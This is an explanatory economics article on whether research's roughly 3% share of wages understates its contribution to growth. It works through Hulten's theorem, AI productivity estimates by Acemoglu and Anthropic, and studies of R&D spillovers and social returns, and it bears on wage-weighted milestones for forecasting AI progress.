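# Why research's small share of wages understates its importance for economic growth

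## What research costs, and how economic growth is measured

Research and development (R&D) is work that aims to produce new knowledge or find new uses for existing knowledge. Rich countries spend around 3% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) on R&D. Yet economists trace much of the long-run rise in living standards to new ideas. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) put US income per person at 25 times its 1820 level.

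The gap between research's small cost and its large effect now matters in practice because of artificial intelligence. Forecasters often describe AI progress as the share of human work that AI can do, weighting each kind of work by its pay. Research counts for very little in that measure. Whether the measure is therefore misleading depends on several linked claims about wages, growth and automation, and economists do not agree on all of them.

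### What counts as research

Statisticians in most countries use a definition of research and development (R&D) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) repeats it for the United States, defining R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken to increase the stock of knowledge", along with the use of that knowledge to devise new applications. All work that meets this definition, and is therefore counted in the official figures, can be called "formal research", whoever pays for it.

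The definition of R&D covers basic research, which seeks understanding with no immediate use in view; applied research, which addresses a specific problem; and development, which uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. Development is by far the largest category. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency that runs the surveys, reports $625 billion for development, $174 billion for applied research and $138 billion for basic research. Companies carry out 77% of American R&D, and much of their work is on software. The typical research dollar pays for something like an engineer working on the next version of a product.

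The official definition of R&D leaves out plenty of inventive work, such as a founder trying a new kind of business or a factory crew getting faster with practice. Companies also have trouble applying the definition. In the 2023 survey, some reviewed their reporting and removed spending that did not qualify, which lowered the national total enough that NCSES warns against comparing it with earlier years.

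### Spending, jobs and wages

The US spent about $993 billion on formal research in 2024, or 3.4% of GDP. The OECD (2026) reports 2.7% for its member countries as a whole, the same as in 2020. Israel (6.8%) and South Korea (5.1%) spend the largest shares of GDP. The US share has risen since 1960 because companies fund more research. Business funding was below 1% of GDP throughout the 1960s and reached 2.54% in 2024, while federal funding fell from a peak of 1.86% in 1964 to 0.63%.

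Research accounts for a smaller share of jobs than of spending. In the average OECD country, the R&D workforce was almost 1.6% of total employment in 2024, according to the OECD's release on research careers (2026). That figure includes technicians and support staff and counts people by the time they spend on R&D, so two half-time researchers count as one full-time researcher. Researchers alone made up 1.1% of employment.

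American companies had the equivalent of 1.95 million full-time R&D employees in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. Universities had another 518,000, according to NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions*. The National Science Board's figures imply a national workforce of roughly 142 million, which makes the comparable R&D share about 1.7%. The true share is somewhat higher because this count leaves out government laboratories, non-profit institutes and contractors. The Board classes a much larger share of American workers, 26%, as the science, technology, engineering and mathematics workforce, but most of them do no R&D.

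The wage share is the fraction of all wages that people earn for doing research. It can't be read directly from the surveys' figures for research spending, because only part of that spending is pay. Of the $681 billion of domestic R&D that US companies funded themselves in 2023, $339 billion went to wages and benefits, $83 billion to stock-based pay and $28 billion to temporary staff, for a total of 66%. The rest went to materials, equipment, outside contracts and other costs.

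Now take 2.7% of GDP, which Jones and Summers treat as the usual level of US research spending over the long run. Two thirds of it is pay, so research pay comes to 1.8% of GDP. Wages of every kind make up about 60% of GDP (economists call this the labour share), and the owners of capital receive the remainder. Hence:

research's share of wages = (2.7% × 2/3) ÷ 0.6 = 3%

The estimated share changes only slightly with the inputs. Using the 2024 spending figure of 3.4% raises it to about 3.8%. With the same spending figure, it is 2.8% if pay includes only wages and benefits, not stock or the cost of temporary staff. The two-thirds ratio comes from companies and may be different for universities or government laboratories. Given this variation, "about 3%" is a fair round number.

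Research's share of wages is higher than its share of jobs because the work pays well. Companies' spending on R&D wages and benefits works out to roughly $200,000 per full-time-equivalent R&D worker. Few of these workers are scientists in the popular sense, and 7% have a PhD, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

### How economists divide up growth

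Comparing that 3% with research's contribution to growth requires breaking growth into its sources. Economists usually start with output per hour of work. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma (2025) splits growth in this measure into better-skilled workers, more capital per worker (capital deepening), and a remainder. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

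Suppose a baker makes 20 loaves an hour. If the owner buys a second oven and output rises to 24, the increase comes from capital deepening. If instead someone finds a better way to prove the dough, and the same baker makes 24 loaves an hour with one oven, TFP has risen.

Statisticians calculate TFP for a whole economy by subtraction. Suppose output per hour grows by 1.8% a year, capital per hour also grows by 1.8%, and workers' skills stay the same. Capital receives about 40% of national income. If each input earns what it adds to output, the extra capital accounts for 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 percentage points of growth. The other 1.08 points are TFP growth. These numbers are made up but realistic. The National Science Board reports that TFP in American business outside farming rose 8% between 2017 and 2024, which works out to 1.1% a year.

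Because TFP is whatever remains after the subtraction, it is an imperfect measure of new ideas. Better management and errors in measuring anything else can also raise it. Sytsma points out that a free search engine adds next to nothing to measured GDP, however useful people find it, and that the accounts treat $100 million spent on a factory as investment but much of the same sum spent on building an AI model and retraining staff as a running cost. New ideas can also take decades to raise productivity. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but US productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the factories around the motors.

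Separating capital from TFP matters because a burst of investment can raise output per hour for several years without much new thinking. This may be happening in the United States. Comparing 2010–19 with the period since 2023, which leaves out the pandemic years, Sytsma finds that capital deepening's contribution to growth in output per hour rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year to 0.9. That was the largest change of any component, while TFP improved only modestly.

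However, investment cannot sustain growth indefinitely. The second oven helps a lot, but the tenth mostly stands idle. In the standard model of growth, which Robert Solow published in 1956, income per person eventually stops rising if productivity stops rising, whatever people save and invest. Better methods keep further investment worthwhile. In the example above, the 0.72 points from capital would therefore fade away if the 1.08 points from TFP disappeared. This is why a growth theorist would attribute all of that growth to TFP, while an accountant attributes only 60% to it.

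### Level effects and growth effects

An improvement can raise output once, which is called a level effect, or raise the rate at which output grows, which is called a growth effect. Suppose an economy produces 100 and grows by 1.8% a year. A level effect might raise output by 5% immediately and leave the growth rate unchanged. A growth effect might raise the growth rate by half a percentage point, to 2.3%, without an immediate jump in output.

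| Years from now | No change | One-time 5% rise | Growth of 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| 10 | 119.5 | 125.5 | 125.5 |
| 50 | 244 | 256 | 312 |

After ten years, the one-time rise and the faster growth have enlarged the economy by the same amount. After fifty, the one-time rise still leaves the economy 5% larger than it would have been, and the faster growth leaves it 28% larger.

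A single year of research has a level effect, as ordinary work does, rather than a growth effect. Jones and Summers show this with a thought experiment in which a country halts all innovation for one year, then resumes with the same projects it would have done otherwise. It reaches every later level of productivity a year late. If innovation was adding 1.8% a year, the country is about 1.8% poorer in every future year than it would have been. A country grows at a steady 1.8% by making such a gain every year. To grow faster, it needs each year's research to add more than a year's research used to.

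### The puzzle, and an argument built on it

Research pay costs 1.8% of one year's GDP. If formal research causes all productivity growth, that research yields 1.8% of GDP in every year that follows. Counting all research costs and not just pay, Jones and Summers estimate a benefit to society of over $10 for each dollar spent. These returns depend heavily on the assumption about formal research, since new businesses and learning on the job may account for much of the growth. But even a fraction of that return would be much larger than research's 3% share of wages suggests.

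*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) puts R&D at "on the order of 3%" of the economy in a footnote, small enough that a model of R&D can take wages and prices in the wider economy as given. But its introduction cites growth models in which AI that speeds up the production of ideas has especially powerful effects on the whole economy.

This bears directly on wage-weighted milestones, which state AI progress as the share of tasks AI can do, with each task counted by the wages people earn for it; Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate growth, has used one in forecasts. The case against them goes like this:

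1. A task's share of wages measures the one-time gain in output from doing that task more cheaply.
2. Research is worth more to society than researchers earn.
3. Research drives long-run growth.
4. Automating research would therefore raise growth a great deal.
5. AI could automate research well before, or well after, it automates most other work.
6. So a milestone that weights tasks by wages gives a false picture of how close AI is to transforming the economy.

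The argument is easy to accept too quickly because several of its separate steps sound like the same point. Research could be badly underpaid relative to its value and still explain only a modest part of growth, if most productivity gains come from inventive work that R&D surveys don't cover. It could also drive growth and yet be hard to speed up. In Jones's model, the gain from AI depends on how many research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how far the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, which limit overall progress because nothing else can substitute for them. For example, even if an AI could design a drug in an afternoon, the drug would still need to go through clinical trials.

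The claim about timing also needs its own evidence. If AI became able to do research at the same pace as other work, AI that reached a milestone of 50% of wages could also do about 50% of research, and the low weight on research would do little harm. The milestone is misleading when AI's progress on research is much faster or slower than its progress on other work. AI would score about 3% if it could do nearly all research but little else, and about 97% if it could do everything except research.

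## When a wage share is the right measure of importance

Weighting work by its pay makes economic sense because, in a competitive economy, a task's share of wages measures how much total output would rise if the task became slightly cheaper to do. Anyone who thinks this weight is wrong for research has to explain why research is an exception.

### Pay and the value of one more worker

Suppose bakers earn $200 a day. A bakery's first baker brings in $500 a day after the cost of flour, the second $300 and the third $200, and a fourth would bring in only $120. The owner hires three, stopping when the amount one more baker adds, which economists call the marginal product, has fallen to the wage. If bakers could add $300 at a rival bakery, the rival would offer more than $200 to attract them. Competition between employers therefore pushes pay towards marginal product.

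Each of the three bakers earns $200, although together they bring in $1,000. Their pay measures the importance of a little more or a little less baking, not of baking as a whole. Similarly, farming's small share of the economy is a decent guide to the value of a slightly better tractor, even though everyone would starve without farming. People sometimes miss this distinction when they argue that research must be worth far more than 3% because growth would stop without it.

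### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten extended this reasoning to a whole economy. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) illustrates his result with oil. If oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% times oil's sales as a share of GDP. If those sales equal 2% of GDP, output falls by 0.02%. You don't need to know how long the supply chains are or how easily drivers can switch to another fuel.

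The derivation is short. GDP, or Y, is the sum of p × y over all tasks, where y is the amount of a task that people do and p is its price. Suppose the people doing one task become slightly more productive, so that y rises by a small fraction g. At existing prices the extra work is worth g × p × y. Prices will then shift and some workers will change jobs, but for a small g this adds almost nothing, because each worker was already adding as much as they could have added anywhere else. Dividing by Y gives:

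proportional rise in GDP = (p × y ÷ Y) × g

If people do the task without much equipment, p × y is simply their wages. Those wages as a share of GDP are the task's share of all wages times the labour share, which is about 0.6. For a small change, the productivity gain g is also about the same as the saving in cost. So:

gain in output = share of wages × labour share × cost saving

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) also weights an improvement in one producer's labour by that producer's wage bill as a share of GDP.

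Suppose wages are 60% of GDP, and a new tool cuts the cost of some tasks by 30%. If those tasks account for 20% of all wages, output rises by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 3.6%, because the tool frees workers whose pay came to 3.6% of GDP, and they add about that much once they find other work. The gain is a one-time increase in the level of output. The same 30% saving on research, which accounts for 3% of wages, would raise output by 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54%.

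Both figures assume the country's capital stock stays the same. But higher productivity makes investment more attractive, and if capital grows in line with output, the gains rise to 6% and 0.9%, because the labour share drops out and each gain equals the share of wages times the saving. Either way, the ordinary tasks matter almost seven times as much as research, and a wage-weighted milestone would be right to weight them accordingly.

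### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known application of the theorem to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024). It estimated, in three steps, that AI would raise US productivity very little over ten years.

The first step was to find the tasks AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rate more than 19,000 work tasks by how much of each AI could do. Acemoglu kept those rated above half, grouped them into occupations and weighted the occupations by wages. These tasks made up 20% of the US wage bill.

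Acemoglu then needed the share of exposed tasks that companies would find worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that companies could profitably automate 23% of exposed computer-vision tasks within ten years, and that AI would cost more than it saved for the rest. Acemoglu had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI, so he applied this one to all of them, which left 4.6% of the economy.

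The last step was the saving on each task. Noy and Zhang had found that people finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that customer service staff worked 14% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu averaged the two to get 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total cost was 14.4%. Putting the steps together:

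0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66%

This is the formula from the worked example with an added term for profitability. It gives a TFP increase of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, arguing that the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognise. For harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, he assumed a labour saving of only 7%. With extra investment included, GDP would be 0.9% to 1.6% higher after ten years.

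Acemoglu left new scientific discoveries out of his estimate. The paper mentions AI's advances in predicting protein structures and finding new crystals, but treats a revolution in "the process of science" as unlikely within ten years. Because the low estimate comes from a model in which AI makes existing tasks cheaper but doesn't change the pace of discovery, it isn't evidence that automating research would have little effect.

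*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu's paper for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while leaving out the most important ones. This is a fair criticism of how people have used the number, but Acemoglu states the exclusion in the introduction.

### Why other estimates are so much higher

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasts of AI's effect on labour productivity growth range from 0.12 points a year (Acemoglu) to 3.5 points (the consultancy McKinsey). Most of these forecasts use some version of the same arithmetic. One OECD estimate multiplies the share of tasks AI could affect (about 30%) by the share of those where using it is profitable (20%) and by the cost saving (30%), giving 0.18 points of TFP growth a year. That is nearly three times Acemoglu's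 figure for TFP, mainly because the OECD assumes twice the saving on total cost.

The AI company Anthropic also relies on Hulten's theorem, but its estimate differs from Acemoglu's by much more. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates that AI would raise annual growth in labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points and in TFP by 1.1 points for ten years. Anthropic used its model, Claude, to estimate from 100,000 user conversations how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged 80%. The calculation assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI for these tasks.

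Anthropic's estimate of the TFP gain from AI over a decade is about 16 times Acemoglu's. Most of the difference comes from the saving per task. Someone who saves 80% of their time gets five times as much done per hour, a gain of 1.6 on Anthropic's logarithmic scale, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27. Most of the rest comes from the share of wages paid for tasks that AI affects. Anthropic's result implies a share of roughly 11%, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6% after excluding unprofitable uses.

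Acemoglu's inputs look too low today, since the experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier. Anthropic's may be too high, because Claude had no data on the time people spent checking or fixing its work afterwards. Controlled trials have mostly found savings between 14% and 56%, and at least one found that AI slowed people down. In a January 2026 follow-up, Anthropic discounted each saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2. The choice of which tasks to count matters even more, since including tasks that appear only rarely in the data would have raised the estimate to about 5 points.

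None of this disagreement is about research, because Anthropic's model also leaves out any acceleration of science. Bontadini and colleagues include innovation as a separate sector that produces software, designs and other commercial knowledge. This sector is much broader than formal research, since it also covers activities such as marketing and business processes. Even so, their central estimate for the United States, up to 1 point a year, is lower than Anthropic's.

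### Large changes and poor substitutes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, and a saving of 80% is large. The theorem can be inaccurate for large changes because a task's share of the economy can shift as its cost changes. Baqaee gives the example of oil, which went from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 as supplies shrank and prices rose. A further loss of the same size would have done about four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that allowing for this effect raises the estimated loss from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

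When a task becomes cheaper, whether its share of spending rises or falls depends on how easily it and other tasks can substitute for each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is 1, people use just enough more of the cheaper task to keep its share constant. When it is below 1, the increase in use doesn't offset the lower price, so the share shrinks. At zero, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

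The table shows how much output rises as the earlier tasks get cheaper. These tasks account for 20% of wages and 12% of GDP. The calculation assumes that the freed workers find other jobs and that the same elasticity holds between these tasks and everything else.

| Fall in the tasks' cost | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 12% | 19% | 32% |
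| 99% | 13% | 26% | 74% |

For a 30% saving, the simple formula's 3.6% is close to all three answers. For a 99% saving, the answers differ by a factor of more than five, and the wage share alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Acemoglu uses an elasticity of about 0.5 between tasks. When Anthropic tried 0.5 for the tasks within each occupation, its estimate of 1.8 points fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. With an elasticity of 1.5, which makes the tasks good substitutes, the estimate rose to between 2.2 and 2.6.

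Baqaee and Farhi's best-known example compares electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, and Hulten's theorem correctly predicts that a 1% loss of efficiency in either would reduce GDP by about the same amount. But if Walmart lost half its capacity, shoppers would go elsewhere, whereas losing half the electricity supply would stop factories, hospitals and most shops. Sales shares don't capture this difference because they reflect what people pay now, not what they would pay in a shortage.

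When inputs are poor substitutes for each other, large losses are worse and large gains are smaller. The effect on gains is the relevant one for AI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. In a talk summarised by Princeton (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti said that GDP would rise by only about 2% if today's software tasks became infinitely productive, because everything else would still take as long as before.

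Over time, the tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of the economy. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift reduced the cumulative growth of US TFP between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

Hulten's theorem also depends on prices reflecting what things are worth. In a perfectly competitive market, buyers value an extra unit of a good at its price, so producing 1% more is worth 1% of the seller's revenue. If some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay, revenue understates the benefit, and so do the wages paid from it.

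Baqaee and colleagues found an example of this among Belgian manufacturers. When a company's number of suppliers grew by 1%, its costs per unit fell by around 0.3%. Under perfect competition, costs would not have fallen, because new suppliers would have charged the full value of what they added. Companies gaining and losing suppliers could account for around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018.

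A wage share can also overstate importance. Acemoglu cites a survey in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 to have everyone they knew, themselves included, stop. Revenue from such a product overstates its value to society.

### Which of these problems applies to research

Large changes and poor substitutes can make the theorem inaccurate for any activity. If AI made accounting nearly free, the gain would depend on how much more accounting people wanted and on what else was holding companies back. The same is true of driving and research. Every wage weight therefore needs to be used carefully once AI's effects become large, but this doesn't show that research's weight in particular is too low. If anything, poor substitutes limit what very cheap research could add, since output would still depend on other tasks.

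A wage share can reflect benefits that last for decades, so research is not an exception simply because its benefits last so long. Bridge builders' pay, for example, reflects the decades of use that whoever pays for the bridge expects. Baqaee and Farhi note that their framework can treat the same good in different years as different goods. A lasting benefit then gets its proper weight, provided somebody pays for it in advance.

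Research's share of wages can understate its importance only if some people benefit from research without paying for it. A company that develops a better battery can charge its customers, but it usually can't charge the rivals who learn from the design or the later inventors who build on it. If it could charge them all, it would bid up researchers' pay until their share of wages matched their value at the margin. How far the 3% share understates the importance of research therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

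## Why researchers are paid less than their work is worth to society

Every hospital in the world can use the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a list of points for the team to confirm before, during and after an operation, without leaving less of it for other hospitals. Economists call such a thing non-rival. A surgeon's work is different, because a surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time. The cost of designing and testing the checklist doesn't depend on how many hospitals use it, but the total benefit grows with each operation that uses it.

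The people who designed the checklist collect almost none of that benefit, because any hospital can copy it for free. Inventors with a patent do better, but patents expire, and they don't stop rivals and later inventors from learning from the invention. Customers who would have paid more than the price also gain without paying in full, according to Jones and Summers. Later inventions can be far removed from the original research. Uber, for example, depends on satellite navigation, which depends on Einstein's general relativity, but nobody could have charged Uber for using general relativity.

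Like the bakery, a company stops hiring researchers when one more would add less to its own revenue than the wage. It doesn't consider what that researcher would add for everyone else. Economists call the gain the company keeps the private return, and the gain to everyone, including the company, the social return.

The shortfall appears mainly in the number of researchers rather than in their salaries, because a company has to match what the same engineer could earn in another job. Companies employ fewer researchers than would be best for society.

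### How much of the gain innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 2.2% of the gains from innovation as profit in American business outside farming since the Second World War, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* Innovators keep about 7% at first, and their profits then shrink over time.

Nordhaus used the dot-com boom to show why this share matters. Suppose productivity growth in the "new economy", then about 5% of output, had jumped from 5% a year to 15% after 1995. Society would have gained about $75 billion a year at first. If technology companies could keep 90% of such gains, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise on the stock market between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 2.2%, the proportional rise would have been about $150 billion.

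Nordhaus's 2.2% figure measures profits, not researchers' pay, and it covers innovation of every kind, including improvements that no R&D department worked on. Dividing research's 3% share of wages by 2.2% therefore doesn't give research's true importance, and the result would be 136%, more than all wages combined.

Studies of individual companies provide a more direct comparison. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated two effects that one company's research has on others. It can help companies that use similar technology, and it can take customers from companies that sell similar products. A maker of car batteries and a maker of phone batteries, for example, can learn from each other without competing. The study measured how similar two companies' technology was by the overlap in their patent classes, and how similar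 their markets were by the overlap in the industries where they made their sales.

Bloom and colleagues measured the effects of companies' research using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. A simple correlation between one company's research and another's success would be misleading, since a promising technology leads every company in the field to spend more and grow faster. The researchers estimated a private return of 21% a year and a social return of 55% after subtracting rivals' losses. Smaller companies had lower social returns because more of their work was in technological niches, where fewer others could use it.

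*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) updated the analysis with data up to 2015 and found a wider gap. Across 1,985 companies, it estimated a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, a ratio of 4.2. When the study used tax changes to isolate cause and effect, the estimated benefit of other companies' research to a company's stock-market value fell by two thirds, although the benefit to its productivity hardly changed.

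Both studies probably miss some of the social return. They measure gains only among sampled companies that work on related technologies, so they leave out university research and most benefits that take decades to appear.

### What a dollar of research returns

An alternative is to add up the costs and benefits of a single invention. In the best-known example, the economist Zvi Griliches found in 1958 that each dollar of research on hybrid corn had produced at least $7 of benefits. But people seldom study failures this way, so such studies can overstate the average return on research. Jones (2022), in *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs*, points out that critics of research spending make the opposite mistake when they cite Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that failed after receiving $535 million in US loan guarantees.

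Jones and Summers avoid the problem by comparing all research spending, successful or not, with all growth:

benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

Here g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate (how much value a benefit loses for each year people wait for it), and x ÷ y is research spending as a share of GDP.

At a discount rate of 5%, receiving $1 every year forever is worth $20 today. If a year of research makes the country 1.8% richer in every later year, the gain is therefore worth 20 × 1.8% = 36% of a year's GDP. The research cost 2.7% of GDP, so each dollar returned 36 ÷ 2.7 = $13.3. Future GDP growth will make the gain larger, but research budgets grow at the same pace, so the two effects cancel out.

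The discount rate matters a lot. The British government's rate of 3.5% would give $19.0, and the 7% that the US government has used would give $9.5. In the table, the rate stays at 5% and one other assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| No change | $13.3 |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Capital deepening gets credit for a third of growth | $8.9 |
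| Cost includes companies' net investment | $5.3 |
| Cost includes all capital deepening | $4.0 |
| Cost includes venture capital | $12.0 |
| Cost includes companies' other spending on innovation | $7.3 |
| Half of growth comes from learning on the job | $6.7 |
| True growth is 0.65 points higher than measured | $18.1 |
| Cost leaves out health research (20% of the total) | $16.7 |
| Benefits include longer lives | $15.8 to $31.9 |

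Companies typically bring a product to market within a few years of the research, while academic research may take 20 years to affect an industry's productivity. Most of the money goes to development, so the average delay, weighted by spending, is about 6.5 years. Assuming a 20-year average is therefore very pessimistic.

A better microchip design is useless until someone builds the chips, so the costs should include capital investment as well as research. The US capital stock is about 3.5 times GDP, so increasing it by 1.8% a year costs 3.5 × 1.8% = 6.3% of GDP. Adding the 2.7% for research brings the total to 9%. The benefits, worth 36% of GDP, are then 4 times the costs.

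However, this $4.0 is the return on research and capital together. To value research alone, one could subtract the cost of the capital from the benefit, which gives (36 − 6.3) ÷ 2.7 = $11. This is closer to the right figure for weighting wages, because the market already pays investors for their capital.

**Other innovation spending.** Including venture capital makes little difference because it has averaged less than 0.3% of GDP. Including companies' other spending on innovation makes more difference, because companies in a survey covering 28 European countries said that R&D was only 55% of what they spent on innovation. Most of the rest went to equipment and software, so this correction overlaps with the one for capital.

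**Learning by doing.** A Swedish ironworks at Horndal became more productive over the years without any formal investment. If half of all growth came from such learning, research would account for only the other half. Some learning depends on research, though. Aircraft workers get faster with each plane they build, but someone has to design the plane first.

If statisticians mistake an improvement in quality for a rise in price, they overstate inflation and understate growth. In 1996, a US government commission estimated the overstatement of inflation at 1.1 percentage points a year. A later estimate, made after the statisticians had changed their methods, was 0.65 points.

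Between 20% and 30% of American R&D aims to improve health, and GDP doesn't include the value of living longer. A cost-benefit calculation can either leave this research out of the costs or add the value of its health gains to the benefits. The second method gives a wide range of estimates because it requires putting a price on years of life.

Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to find an average return below $4, and Jones later gave a conservative estimate of at least $5. Combining the corrections can give a lower figure, such as $2.0 if all capital deepening counts as a cost and half of growth requires no spending.

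A more basic assumption is that growth would stop without the spending. The formula counts all growth in income per person as a return on research budgets. If formal research caused only a fifth of growth, the $13.3 would fall to $2.7. Research would still pay for itself if it caused at least 7.5% of growth, or about 20% if the benefits took 20 years to arrive. The formula can't be used to estimate the true percentage.

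### The value of the next dollar

The $13.3 figure is an average, like the bakery's takings per baker, but a wage weight should reflect what a little more research would add. If companies and governments fund the best projects first, the next dollar spent on research will return less than the average dollar.

Jones and Summers estimate how much less with a growth model that has two unknowns. The first, σ, is the percentage increase in new ideas from 1% more research effort. It is below 1 if extra researchers partly repeat each other's work. The second, θ, describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and is higher when old ideas help more. Then:

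value of the next dollar = average value × σ ÷ (1 + (σ − θ) × g ÷ r)

Nobody knows θ or σ, but together they must be consistent with actual US growth. If research effort grows by 2% a year and productivity by 1.8%, a higher θ requires a lower σ. With θ = 0, σ has to be 0.9, and the next dollar is worth $9.0. With θ = 0.5, σ falls to 0.45 and the value to $6.1. Across the paper's range of assumptions, the value runs from $3.7 to $11.4.

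These results depend on the 2% growth rate used for the US labour force. If research effort has grown faster, each extra researcher has achieved less. At 4% a year, the $9.0 would fall to $5.2. All of these figures also start from $13.3, so they assume that all growth comes from formal research and that there is no delay.

Funders are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, which is one reason to expect the next dollar of funding to be worth nearly as much as the average dollar. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted how well the investments later did. If funders can't tell good projects from bad ones, the projects they turn down may be about as good as those they accept.

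### Duplication, rivalry and harder discoveries

Research can also be worth less to society than to the company that pays for it. Two laboratories may race to make the same discovery, and one of them wastes its effort. A manufacturer that finds a slightly cheaper way to build a machine may take the whole market and profit greatly from its rivals' customers, while society saves only a few dollars per machine. And if researchers make the easy discoveries first, each discovery leaves harder problems for later researchers.

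Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, asked whether these problems could overturn the usual finding that research has a high social return. (This is Charles Jones, not Summers's co-author Benjamin Jones.) Earlier studies had compared industries' research spending with their productivity growth. They found an average return of about 28% a year within the industry that did the research, and nearly 100% after including the industries that bought its products. But these studies treated research like any other investment and ignored its effects on later research.

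The paper treats an idea as something society buys, holds for a year and then sells. The return is a dividend, made up of the extra output and any help or harm to later research, plus the gain or loss from the change in what the idea would cost to discover. The older studies measured only the extra output.

The missing pieces almost cancel. If each discovery makes the next one harder, future researchers lose, but already having today's idea becomes more valuable because finding it later would cost more. If discoveries instead make later ones easier, both effects reverse. In either case, the net effect is zero or positive, and no larger than the economy's growth rate. The 28% is therefore slightly too low, if anything.

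Duplicated research and competitors' lost profits don't change this conclusion. An industry's research spending already includes the money wasted on duplicate projects, and its productivity doesn't rise just because customers switch companies.

Jones and Williams used a social return of 28% and a normal return on investment of 7% to calculate that the best level of research spending would be at least four times the actual level. In the version published in 1998, they estimated two to four times. The argument applies to research by companies, not to basic science, and it depends on the 28% figure. That figure comes from correlations, which could partly reflect industries spending more on research when their prospects are good.

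A return of 28 cents a year forever, discounted at 7%, is worth $4 today. This is close to the ratios of 2.6 and 4.2 from the company studies, which used different data and methods. If companies do research until the last dollar spent brings them one dollar back, these ratios can correct research's share of wages:

3% × 2.6 = 8%

3% × 4.2 = 13%

By this measure, a small improvement in research matters about as much as the same improvement in ordinary work that earns 8% to 13% of all wages. That is a large correction, but research still matters less than the tasks in the earlier example, which earned 20% of wages. It would matter more than those tasks only if the next dollar spent on research were worth over $6.7. At the full $13.3, research would matter as much as ordinary work that earns 40% of all wages.

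### Which other workers add more or less than they earn

Correcting the weight for research alone would be unfair to other occupations whose work benefits people who don't pay for it. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015) collects estimates of these effects to study how taxes influence career choice. It expresses each estimate as the gain or loss to everyone else per dollar earned in the profession.

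The table's last column adds that gain or loss to the profession's share of income. For example, the result for teaching is 3.2% × (1 + 2.28) = 10.5%.

| Profession | Share of US income, 2005 | Effect on others per dollar earned | Share after counting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +$9.28 | 18.5% |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +$2.28 | 10.5% |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +$0.15 | 4.5% |
| Law | 2.1% | −$0.10 | 1.9% |
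| Finance | 4.3% | −$0.33 | 2.9% |

Research has by far the largest effect on others, but the figure relies heavily on one estimate by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel. They valued the benefits of medical research that researchers don't capture at more than 15% of GDP, mostly because people live longer. Lockwood and colleagues divide a profession's total effect by its total income, which for research is the income of all professors and scientists, including those in fields that save no lives. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show what one more researcher would add. GDP leaves out the value of a longer life, so most of this gain wouldn't appear in growth statistics.

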